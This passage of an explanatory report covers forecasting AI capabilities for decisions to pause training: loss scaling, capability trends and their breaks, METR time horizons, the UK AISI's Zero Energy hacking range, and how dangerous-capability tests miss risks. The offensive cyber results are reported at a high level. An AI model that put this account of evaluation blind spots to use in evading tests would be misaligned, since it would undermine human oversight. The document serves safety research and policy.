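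The network also gives a range for each prediction. Ranges meant to contain the true score 80 per cent of the time did so 78 per cent of the time, so a developer could use them to set a cautious limit. The forecast could help a developer decide whether to finish a training run, but it comes too late to help them decide whether to start one. So far the evidence comes from models with at most 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the forecasts don't extend past pretraining.

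Models trained with similar compute can differ widely in capability because of post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the upper limit of what models with a given amount of pretraining compute achieve, instead of a single expected score. This is more useful for safety decisions, since a developer worried about catastrophe wants to know how capable a model could become with skilled post-training. The estimate is still based on past models, and a new training method could raise the limit.

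*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) only tries to rank models, based on how well they predict the text of experts' solutions. A developer could learn from a ranking that its next model will probably be better at chemistry than its last one, but not whether it will be good enough to be dangerous.

### Forecasting agents a year ahead

Few forecasters have published predictions about frontier models that others could later check. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, did so in February 2025. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted how well the best AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps) would do on three demanding tests at the start of 2026.

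The researchers first compared six methods on past results from 38 models. Two predicted scores directly from a model's compute or release date. The other four predicted a general measure of ability, then converted it into a score. For the real forecasts, the researchers used the release date to predict a model's Elo rating, then used that rating to predict its test scores. An Elo rating is similar to a chess rating and is based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. This method doesn't use loss, because companies rarely published it.

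| Test | Basic agent, January 2026 | Well-equipped agent, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, expert = 1) | 0.73 | No forecast |

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, scored about 81 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. The forecast for well-equipped agents was therefore only a few points too high, a good result for a forecast made almost a year ahead. The overestimate was surprising because some of the forecasters had expected the forecasts to be too low, since they left out recent advances in letting models reason for longer.

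On software tasks, the difference between a basic and a well-equipped agent is 33 points, much larger than the error in the forecast. The difference reflects elicitation, the effort people put into the tools, prompts and software around the model. A developer could predict a model's underlying ability correctly and still be badly wrong about what users would get out of it.

The forecast for AI research was the least precise, although it is the one closest to the dangers that developers worry about. The team expected agents to match experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, but its 95 per cent range ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for a developer to time a pause. The team had few frontier models to learn from, and the testers who produced the RE-Bench results had made little effort to get the best performance out of them.

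### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Better data on loss became available in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published figures for their own models. In his December article, Kaplan compared loss with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, and Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) report the same figures, apart from rounding.

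| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so losses can only be compared within a company. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A forecaster who knew both losses in advance would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4.5 would be more capable. Reinforcement learning explains the difference, as it does between GPT-4o and o3.

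Anthropic's three Sonnet models had almost identical pretraining losses, yet their index scores rose by 10.5 points between June 2024 and February 2025. On the public version of the index, the best models have gained about 16.6 points a year, or 11 points in eight months. If the two versions use roughly the same scale, Claude improved at about the usual rate for the best models, despite almost no change in pretraining loss.

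Smaller mismatches between loss and ability have continued in 2026. An internal Anthropic model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5, released in September, but scored slightly lower. Across larger gaps between models, though, loss and ability have improved together. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model in November had a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3, so both had improved greatly since the Sonnet models.

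Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss is a rough guide to its minimum capability but not its maximum. This means a base model with a low loss will probably become capable, but one with a higher loss may become just as capable after enough reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5's loss suggested it would outscore o3, but it didn't, so even the minimum is only approximate.

Loss tracks a model's scores much more closely when combined with its release date. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. He found that a formula based only on the base model's loss and the finished model's release date explained 90 per cent of the variation in overall scores. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent range of 4.8 to 9.0. The date stands in for improvements in post-training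 and other techniques, so the formula should work while these improve steadily, but it would have missed a sudden advance such as the one from GPT-4o to o1. Ivanov also fitted the formula to existing models, which is easier than forecasting new ones, and he is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' models.

He got nearly the same result whether he measured loss on web pages, code or other text. But in the experiments that Lourie and colleagues examined, that choice could reverse the ranking of two sets of models on a single task. His result was probably more stable because an overall score averages over many abilities, whose irregularities partly cancel out. That averaging doesn't help a forecaster who wants to predict one dangerous ability.

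### What a developer can know before the run starts

After OpenAI published its models' losses, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). For example, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model with a loss (log-perplexity) of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI could link that loss to the ability only after seeing the results.

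Yudkowsky's remark is hard to check because companies kept these figures secret, so outsiders had no graph to make predictions about. But it agrees with the rest of the evidence. If a developer keeps to familiar methods, it can forecast a training run's loss well and the model's overall strength fairly well before the run starts. It can forecast a particular ability if small models already show some of it, or if hints can bring it out. It has little basis for saying that a dangerous ability no model has shown will stay absent.

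Loss forecasts are therefore more useful for warning of a capability jump than for ruling one out. A developer that expects an unusually large improvement in its base model has a good reason to pause before training it, or at least to test it several times during training. But even if the developer expects almost no improvement, reinforcement learning may still produce a jump. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were almost three years apart but had similar pretraining losses, although a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may make the losses harder to compare. A developer relying on loss forecasts alone would have had almost no warning of capability gains over that period.

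The scale-up model gives a rough estimate of how much this blind spot weakens the case for monitoring. Suppose that half of dangerous scale-ups are dangerous because of pretraining and half because of reinforcement learning. If loss forecasts catch 90 per cent of the first group and none of the second, the detection probability is 45 per cent. With the model's starting numbers, a developer that relied on these forecasts alone would have an expected loss of 8.2, slightly worse than the 8 from pausing immediately. Other warnings would need to improve detection only a little to make monitoring the better policy.

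## Extrapolating trends that can change speed

Forecasts based on pretraining loss miss whatever reinforcement learning adds. A calendar trend avoids this problem because it uses the scores of finished models. The forecaster plots each score against the model's release date, draws a line through the points and extends it. The line reflects every source of improvement, including ones the forecaster knows nothing about. It stays accurate only while the combined rate of improvement from those sources is constant, and the forecaster can't tell from the line when that rate will change.

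### How much notice a trend gives

The notice that a trend gives is a simple division:

time left = distance to the limit / rate of progress

Suppose developers agree to stop when log-perplexity reaches a certain limit, and the best model is still 0.03 above it. If log-perplexity falls by 0.022 a year, they have about 16 months. If it falls by 0.156 a year, they have 2.3 months. Cotra and Denain found both rates in OpenAI's figures, the slower one before February 2026 and the faster one after.

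At the earlier rate, loss falls by 0.011 in six months, so a developer that needs six months to arrange a pause might set an alarm 0.011 above the limit. At the later rate, the same alarm would give less than four weeks' notice. To get six months' notice, the developer would have to set the alarm 0.078 above the limit, seven times as far.

The developer also needs time to notice that the rate has changed. Suppose single measurements scatter by about 0.01 around the trend, and the developer accepts that the trend has broken once loss is 0.02 below the old line. The gap grows by 0.134 a year, so it would reach 0.02 after about eight weeks. If the limit was 0.03 away when the change began, only about two weeks would then remain. The delay could be longer in practice, because a developer gets a new measurement only when it has a new base model to test.

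### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI's November 2026 figures cover 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain work with METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do. They call the change in 2026 "a very striking acceleration", but also discuss what further data would help interpret it. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

The earlier fitted line averages over very uneven progress. According to overfeed.news, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. That fall of 0.08 took about a year, but at the fitted rate it would have taken more than three and a half. Log-perplexity then hardly moved, and GPT-4o was still at 0.904 in May 2024. A forecaster who had seen only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have expected a fall of 0.08 a year. The actual rate was far lower until 2026 and then about twice as high.

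Some of the apparent acceleration could come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. It has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. Without a correction, the change would have hidden some real progress and made the earlier line too flat. If it hid a 0.04 drop in loss, the earlier rate was about 0.03 a year, and the later rate is about five times as fast instead of seven. The tokenizer changed in 2024, so it also can't explain a fall that began in 2026.

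The test set is a bigger worry. OpenAI acknowledges that it is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. The test set also consists entirely of code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future gains to come from work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. A model trained on more code would probably improve more on this test than at predicting ordinary prose, so measuring losses on other kinds of text would show how general the acceleration is.

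### Two years of work arriving at once

Even if the fall is real, it may not continue at the same speed. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer gw (2026) argues that METR should have considered a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before it succeeded with a model known as Spud, which appeared around March 2026, close to the break in the trend. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once it had solved the pretraining problem, OpenAI could apply its accumulated research and spare computing power in a few quick steps.

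If gw is right, the later line mixes new progress with delayed progress. Spreading the whole fall since early 2024 evenly over the period gives an underlying rate of about 0.06 a year. The table shows the time left at each rate.

| Distance to the limit | Earlier rate (0.022 a year) | Catch-up explanation (0.06 a year) | Later rate (0.156 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 months | 2 months | 3 weeks |
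| 0.03 | 16 months | 6 months | 2.3 months |
| 0.10 | 4.5 years | 20 months | 8 months |

Even if the more reassuring explanation is right, there is much less time left than the trend suggested before the break. That explanation also implies that another jump could follow whenever a developer solves a problem that has held it back for years. Outsiders would struggle to predict when such a jump will come, since they rarely know which problems a company is close to solving.

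### When general capability sped up

Progress in finished models sped up at a different time from progress in pretraining. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 90 per cent faster around April 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat. Anyone watching only one of these measures would have missed the acceleration in the other.

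OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, in September 2024. Epoch dates the change several months earlier. The fitting method may explain the gap, because if two lines have to meet at the break, a sudden rise in September can pull the meeting point earlier.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. It ran this test on four measures: the capabilities index, METR's measure of task length, a mathematics index and a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML.

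Three of the four had sped up. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described these three best. Reasoning models made a single jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. In a related analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models gain 14 points a year on its capabilities index, while non-reasoning models gain 6.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress may have sped up less on tasks where answers are harder to check.

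Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch could not determine the exact growth rate. This uncertainty matters more when the dangerous threshold is further away. Suppose the index is rising by 14 points a year, and forecasters disagree about whether that rate will stay constant or grow by half every year. A threshold 7 points away would be reached in 6 months at the constant rate and 5.5 months at the growing rate. For a threshold 35 points away, the forecasts would be 30 months and 21 months. A new break in the trend would be more serious for the nearer threshold, because there would be less time to notice it.

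The index also combines companies that sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of pseudonymous posts begun in 2024, points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI alone. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models roughly doubled in late 2025, and the author suspects that the same advance in reinforcement learning had reached Anthropic later. If so, a forecaster could have predicted this second acceleration by asking which companies had not yet adopted a method that had worked elsewhere.

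It is also unclear whether Anthropic's change was a faster trend, a jump or both. METR fitted a recent trend of 29 points a year to an Anthropic version of the index and rejected a jump alone as the explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a rate about 1.6 times the old one, also fits well. After a jump, a developer can go back to planning with something like the old rate, but a lasting increase in the rate brings every later threshold closer.

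### Longer and longer tasks

METR estimates how long each of a set of software tasks takes a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives the doubling time of the time horizon as about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

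The choice of period greatly changes the forecast. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours in November 2025. By the end of 2026, the horizon would reach about 19 hours if it doubled every 210 days and about 39 hours if it doubled every 135 days.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra considered both the long trend and the possible acceleration and forecast a median horizon of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

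The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. If the true figure is at the bottom of that range, the model barely improved on its predecessor. Cotra relied more on the results for individual tasks. Of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research had also become harder to measure.

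The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error in those task times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 135 days, that shifts the date at which models reach any given task length by more than five months. A forecaster who knew the growth rate almost exactly could therefore still be unable to time a six-month pause.

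### Whether anyone forecast the breaks

Outside forecasters have a poor record of predicting changes in speed. Cotra allowed for some acceleration in 2026, but far too little. In February, the same month Opus 4.6 came out, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and placed its turning point in the past, which would mean growth was already slowing.

Greenblatt's experience was the opposite. He had seen reasonable arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, with time horizons perhaps reaching eight hours by August, as companies scaled up reinforcement learning and trained much larger models. The companies did both, but progress was only about 50 per cent faster than the historical rate and included no very large jump. A developer that paused because of those arguments would have responded to a false alarm.

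Outsiders also learned of the breaks late. Epoch's estimate of the April 2024 acceleration uses data through December 2025. METR could identify the February 2026 break only in November, after OpenAI had published its losses. At the later rate, loss fell by about 0.12 between February and November, four times the distance to the limit in the first example.

OpenAI was better placed, because it had the measurements and knew what its researchers were working on. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, has now made a forecast that others can check. He thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could arrive as soon as 2027, and Lorica adds that he expects AI to contribute to the discoveries. The forecast is a useful warning, but it leaves out how large the advance would be and which month it would come.

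### A sudden result in cybersecurity

An individual dangerous ability can change much faster than a general index. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI agents can break into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

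AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the details.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
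| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The result shows a sharp difference between one generation of models and the next. It does not show that the models could break into any well-run company, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave them extra access at the start.

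The general index moved much less. Epoch AI's *Models* lists scores of 162 and 159 for OpenAI's releases of 9 July 2026 and 166 for its release of 3 September. Judging by the dates, these appear to be the GPT-5.6 family and GPT-6 Astra. At the usual 14 points a year, a gain of four to seven points takes about three to six months. The best score from any company had already reached 162 in April, so the frontier rose four points in more than four months, slightly slower than usual.

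Such a small general gain could have this effect if the task requires many steps, as in the earlier example of a ten-step attack. Eleven successes in eleven runs imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate of at least 76 per cent. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all ten of its runs, its true rate could still have been as high as 26 per cent. With ten equally hard steps, raising the success rate at each step from 87 to 97 per cent could raise the overall rate from 26 to 76 per cent. Scoring the steps separately might have shown how close GPT-5.6 Sol was to succeeding.

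The advance was partly foreseen, since OpenAI had warned in August that Astra might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. Hacking is also a skill that Epoch would expect to accelerate, because a computer can easily check whether an attack worked. But AISI could not have predicted from either the index or the trend in task length that the first Astra model it tested would compromise its new network.

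### Jumps in earlier technologies

Large jumps are rare in the history of technology. In a 2020 study, the research group AI Impacts examined 38 historical trends, such as the size of ships and the speed of communication across the Atlantic. It counted an advance as a large discontinuity if it equalled at least a century of progress at the previous rate. Ten events clearly met this standard, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. About a third of the trends contained at least one large discontinuity.

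That proportion is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends in the hope of finding jumps. Even in this sample, only about 1.4 per cent of new data points were large jumps, but they accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress. If a danger threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere along such a trend, it would have about a 14 per cent chance of falling inside a large jump, ten times the estimate from counting jumps.

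The study is less informative about smaller jumps that could still ruin a plan for a pause. OpenAI's loss fell by about as much in the nine months after February 2026 as it would have in five years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts would not count that as a discontinuity, because it required ten years of progress for even a small one. But the same fall would cut a warning time of 16 months to a few weeks. History suggests that jumps equal to a century of progress are unlikely in any given year, but it doesn't show how often progress gets several years ahead of its trend.

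### A jump on one graph and not another

Whether there is a jump can depend on the metric. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, so the explosive power one aircraft could carry rose suddenly. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

AI measures have the same problem. Opus 4.6 added about seven hours to the five-hour time horizon of Opus 4.5. In hours, that was a bigger gain than all earlier progress combined. On the logarithmic scale that METR normally uses, it was one and a quarter doublings, or less than six months of progress at the 2025 rate. The horizontal axis matters too, and Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. If OpenAI used far more compute in 2026, the models might fall on the old curve, in which case the break would reflect a spending decision that the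 company could have announced in advance.

A capability index does not remove this ambiguity, because its units come from a statistical model. Epoch's mathematics index, for example, assumes that a model's chance of answering a question is

chance = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

where σ is again an S-shaped curve and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent counts as one unit of ability, and a rise from 50 to 88 per cent counts as two. Another S-shaped curve could fit the answers about as well and give different distances. The order of the models would hardly change, but a straight line might become a bend. The tests also change along with the models, so two indices that appear to confirm each other's acceleration may share the same distortion.

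For a decision about pausing, the most useful measure of capability is the one closest to the harm, though such measures are also the most likely to jump. A developer worried about cyberattacks, for example, learns more from the success rate and cost of a complete attack than from an index of general ability, even if the index follows a smoother trend.

### Gradual or sudden progress

The longest-running version of this dispute is between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that many people will be trying to build powerful AI, so somebody will usually build a slightly worse version first. He expected these weaker systems to be changing the economy already when the most dangerous ones arrive, and world output to double over four years before it first doubled within one. Doubling in four years requires growth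 of about 19 per cent a year, so even his "slow" scenario is extremely fast by historical standards.

Yudkowsky expects more abrupt change. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and have a broadly similar design, but only humans build cities and rockets. He thinks AI could cross a similar threshold, after which a modest improvement has enormous effects. Trends in loss or test scores don't show where that threshold lies, so they could stay smooth even as AI crosses it.

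Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding near-term events on which their predictions differed. One was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8 per cent and Yudkowsky more than 16. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. Yudkowsky had the better forecast, but the result is only mild evidence for his theory of progress, because he thought it only about twice as likely as Christiano did.

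The results from 2026 fit parts of both views. General ability rose in fairly small steps, as Christiano would expect, and weaker models had shown worrying hacking skills before Astra. But one of those small steps separated a model that never broke into Zero Energy from one that always did. So a particular danger can arrive suddenly even when general ability improves gradually.

If Christiano is right, waiting is safer, provided that developers test often and can stop quickly, because weaker systems should reveal most dangers first. If Yudkowsky is right, a developer that waits for a clear sign may not get one, so it has to stop while the evidence still looks harmless. The scale-up model shows how confident someone has to be in gradual progress to prefer monitoring to an immediate pause. Suppose that tests catch 80 per cent of dangers in time if progress is gradual and 10 per cent if it is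 sudden. With the model's starting numbers, monitoring is better if the chance of gradual progress is above about 55 per cent. If the next scale-up has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous instead of 10, the chance of gradual progress has to be above about 96 per cent.

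## Dangerous-capability tests as alarms

AISI let GPT-6 Astra try to break into Zero Energy and found that it could. The main advantage of a dangerous-capability evaluation over a forecast is that it measures the ability itself. Testers don't need a theory of how abilities emerge, and they can detect an ability whether it came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or better tools. They can also start before training ends by testing copies of the model saved along the way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cautions that a standard test may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning, which is further training on more specific material. A developer that wants a warning during pretraining may therefore have to give each saved copy some quick post-training before testing it.

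A dangerous-capability test serves as an alarm for someone deciding whether to pause. Its value depends on the probability that it reveals a danger early enough for the developer to pause (d) and on its false-alarm rate (f). The delay before a result arrives also matters, because a long delay lowers d.

### Where a test can miss a danger

Testers choose a potentially dangerous ability, build tasks that measure it, draw out the model's best performance, compare the result with a threshold and decide what to do. They can miss a real danger at any step.

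Test designers choose which abilities to test by working out, usually with outside experts, how an AI could cause serious harm. They don't build tests for dangers that nobody has thought of.

The tasks may then measure something easier or narrower than the danger. Open Philanthropy gives the example of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the hardest of which take people days. It measures a precursor to catastrophic hacking ability but doesn't directly test whether a model can discover unknown flaws in well-defended systems. Biological tests often focus on a bottleneck, a skill without which experts think an attack would fail, such as laboratory technique. If a model can't supply that skill, the testers conclude that the risk is low, but they are wrong if an attacker can get round the bottleneck. Simulating most of an attack avoids assuming that one skill is essential, but such studies can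 take months when they involve human volunteers.

Next, the testers have to measure the most the model can do. A model that refuses to answer scores zero, just like one that can't answer, so they have to tell refusal apart from inability.

A test result can fall on the wrong side of a threshold by chance. METR runs each of its tasks six times, and a model that succeeds on one attempt in five has a 26 per cent chance of failing all six. Averages can also hide particular strengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours for GPT-5. Of the tasks roughly that long, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. A model could therefore be reliable at one dangerous task while its average score stayed below the alarm level.

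Even the choice of statistical method can determine whether an alarm sounds. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises METR's time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A model measured at ten hours would then have a time horizon of about 13 to 15 hours. If the alarm level were 12 hours, the model would trigger it only when failed human attempts were taken into account.

Finally, a correct test result is useful only if someone acts on it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends some separation between a model's testers and its developers, and making clear who is responsible for the decisions that follow a test.

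These errors compound. If testers get each of the five steps right 90 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones went well, they catch only 59 per cent of dangers. If their success rate at just one step falls to 60 per cent, they catch 39 per cent, which is less than the 48 per cent that monitoring needed in the scale-up model's starting case.

### What a clean result is worth

If a test raises no alarm, the remaining probability of danger is

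p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the probability of danger before the test. The top line is the chance of a danger that the test misses. The bottom line adds the chance of a harmless scale-up that sets off no alarm.

Suppose 10 in every 100 scale-ups are dangerous and the test raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of the harmless ones. A test that catches 70 per cent of dangers misses 3 of the 10 dangerous scale-ups and raises no alarm for 81 of the 90 harmless ones. After a clean result, the remaining risk is 3 in 84, or 3.6 per cent. If the test catches only 30 per cent of dangers, the remaining risk is 8 per cent.

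| Dangers caught | Clean result, risk was 10% | Clean result, risk was 20% | Alarm, risk was 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 25% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 12.2% | 36% |
| 70% | 3.6% | 7.7% | 44% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 50% |

In the scale-up model, a pause was worthwhile when the probability of danger was above 6 per cent. A clean result from the 70 per cent test justifies continuing for someone whose initial estimate was 10 per cent, but not for someone who started at 20. An alarm from the 30 per cent test still raises an estimate of 10 per cent to 25, so even a weak test can justify stopping, though a clean result from it may not justify continuing.

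In practice, d is an estimate. Measuring it would require a record of how many models turned out to be dangerous and how many of those the tests had caught.

Running more tests raises d much less if the tests share a flaw. Suppose that each test catches 70 per cent of dangers and that careful follow-up keeps the false-alarm rate for the whole set at 10 per cent. If the tests fail independently, two clean results reduce the risk from 10 to 1.1 per cent, and ten reduce it to less than one in a million. But if no test can find the danger in a fifth of dangerous cases, perhaps because all of them use the same inadequate tools, two clean results leave a risk of 2.6 per cent and the next eight reduce it only to 2.4 per cent. A developer would learn more from one test that works differently, such as one by an outside team with its own tools.

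### Better tools after the test

A test score is closer to a minimum than a maximum, because someone with better tools or more patience may get more out of the same model. METR tries to narrow the gap between the score and what the model can do. It first tests a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, on a small set of practice tasks. If the model fails for reasons unrelated to its ability, METR adjusts the scaffold, then moves to a larger, separate set of tasks. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish.

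The gap can still be large. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the improvements they surveyed, such as better prompts and tools, raised scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some raised them more than a twentyfold increase would. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* describes AISI's finding that scaffolding, the tools and software built around a model, remains a key factor in advancing the frontier.

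A small improvement in tools can greatly increase the chance that an attack with many steps succeeds. In the earlier example of a ten-step attack, a tool that raised the chance of success at each step from 80 to 90 per cent would raise the chance of completing the attack from 11 to 35 per cent.

A model that passes its tests can therefore become dangerous later without any further training. Developers can test it again when better tools appear, but according to Open Philanthropy, it is still an open question which advances should trigger a new test and how anyone would notice them. If the model is available to download, its developer can't withdraw it after a later test raises an alarm.

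Tests can also overstate the danger. Testers may be more skilled than most attackers, and they often switch off safeguards that a user would face. Test tasks are also cleaner than real work. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it used automatic scoring. But a developer that fears catastrophe needs to know what the most capable attacker could do, so underestimates are the more serious error.

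### Tests that models have outgrown

An easy test can reassure people only while models fail it. If a model can't complete a simple hacking exercise, it probably can't break into a well-defended network. If it completes the exercise, testers learn much less, because both dangerous and harmless models can pass. Once every new model passes, d and f are both 100 per cent and the alarm carries no information. Open Philanthropy therefore wants tests hard enough to "rule in" a risk, meaning a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm.

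AI models can improve quickly on hard tests. When the mathematics test FrontierMath came out in late 2024, the best models scored under 2 per cent. By early 2025, OpenAI had reported 25 per cent for o3, although o3 used far more computing power per problem than the earlier models.

METR's task suite reached its limit in 2026. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had too few tasks that long, and Cotra adds that human completion times were more often guesses for long tasks than for shorter ones. Opus 4.6 had solved most of the longest tasks at least once but only four reliably, so METR could tell that the model was strong but not how strong.

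Replacing such a test is slow and expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost over a million dollars. The new tasks may already be too easy for the latest models by the time they are built.

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues used new tests of abilities relevant to AI research and found that these abilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Models did less well where success depended on judgement. When asked to design new evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered clearly useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

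This is some evidence that models could not yet automate all of AI research. It also explains why measurement is getting harder. A computer can mark programming tasks quickly, but those tasks are becoming too easy for models. Open-ended tasks still separate models from people, but experts have to mark them by hand, which takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement. So the ability that might accelerate AI progress most is one of the hardest to build a fast alarm for.

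When Opus 4.6 reached the top of some of Anthropic's own tests, the company looked for other evidence by asking 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague. They said it could not. Their answer is informative because they use the model every day, but outsiders have reason to be wary of a company's survey of its own staff.

Researchers can also measure whether people work faster with AI, but that has become harder too, because many programmers now run several agents at once. This complicates any measure based on the time taken to finish each task (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026).

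Another approach is to let an independent group assess the company from inside. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers had extensive access to Anthropic. They found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress there, according to Newsroom America. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Such an assessment can detect things that no standard test measures, but the public has to trust the assessors' judgement, and a government would probably need to see the redacted evidence before ordering a pause.

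### The time between tests

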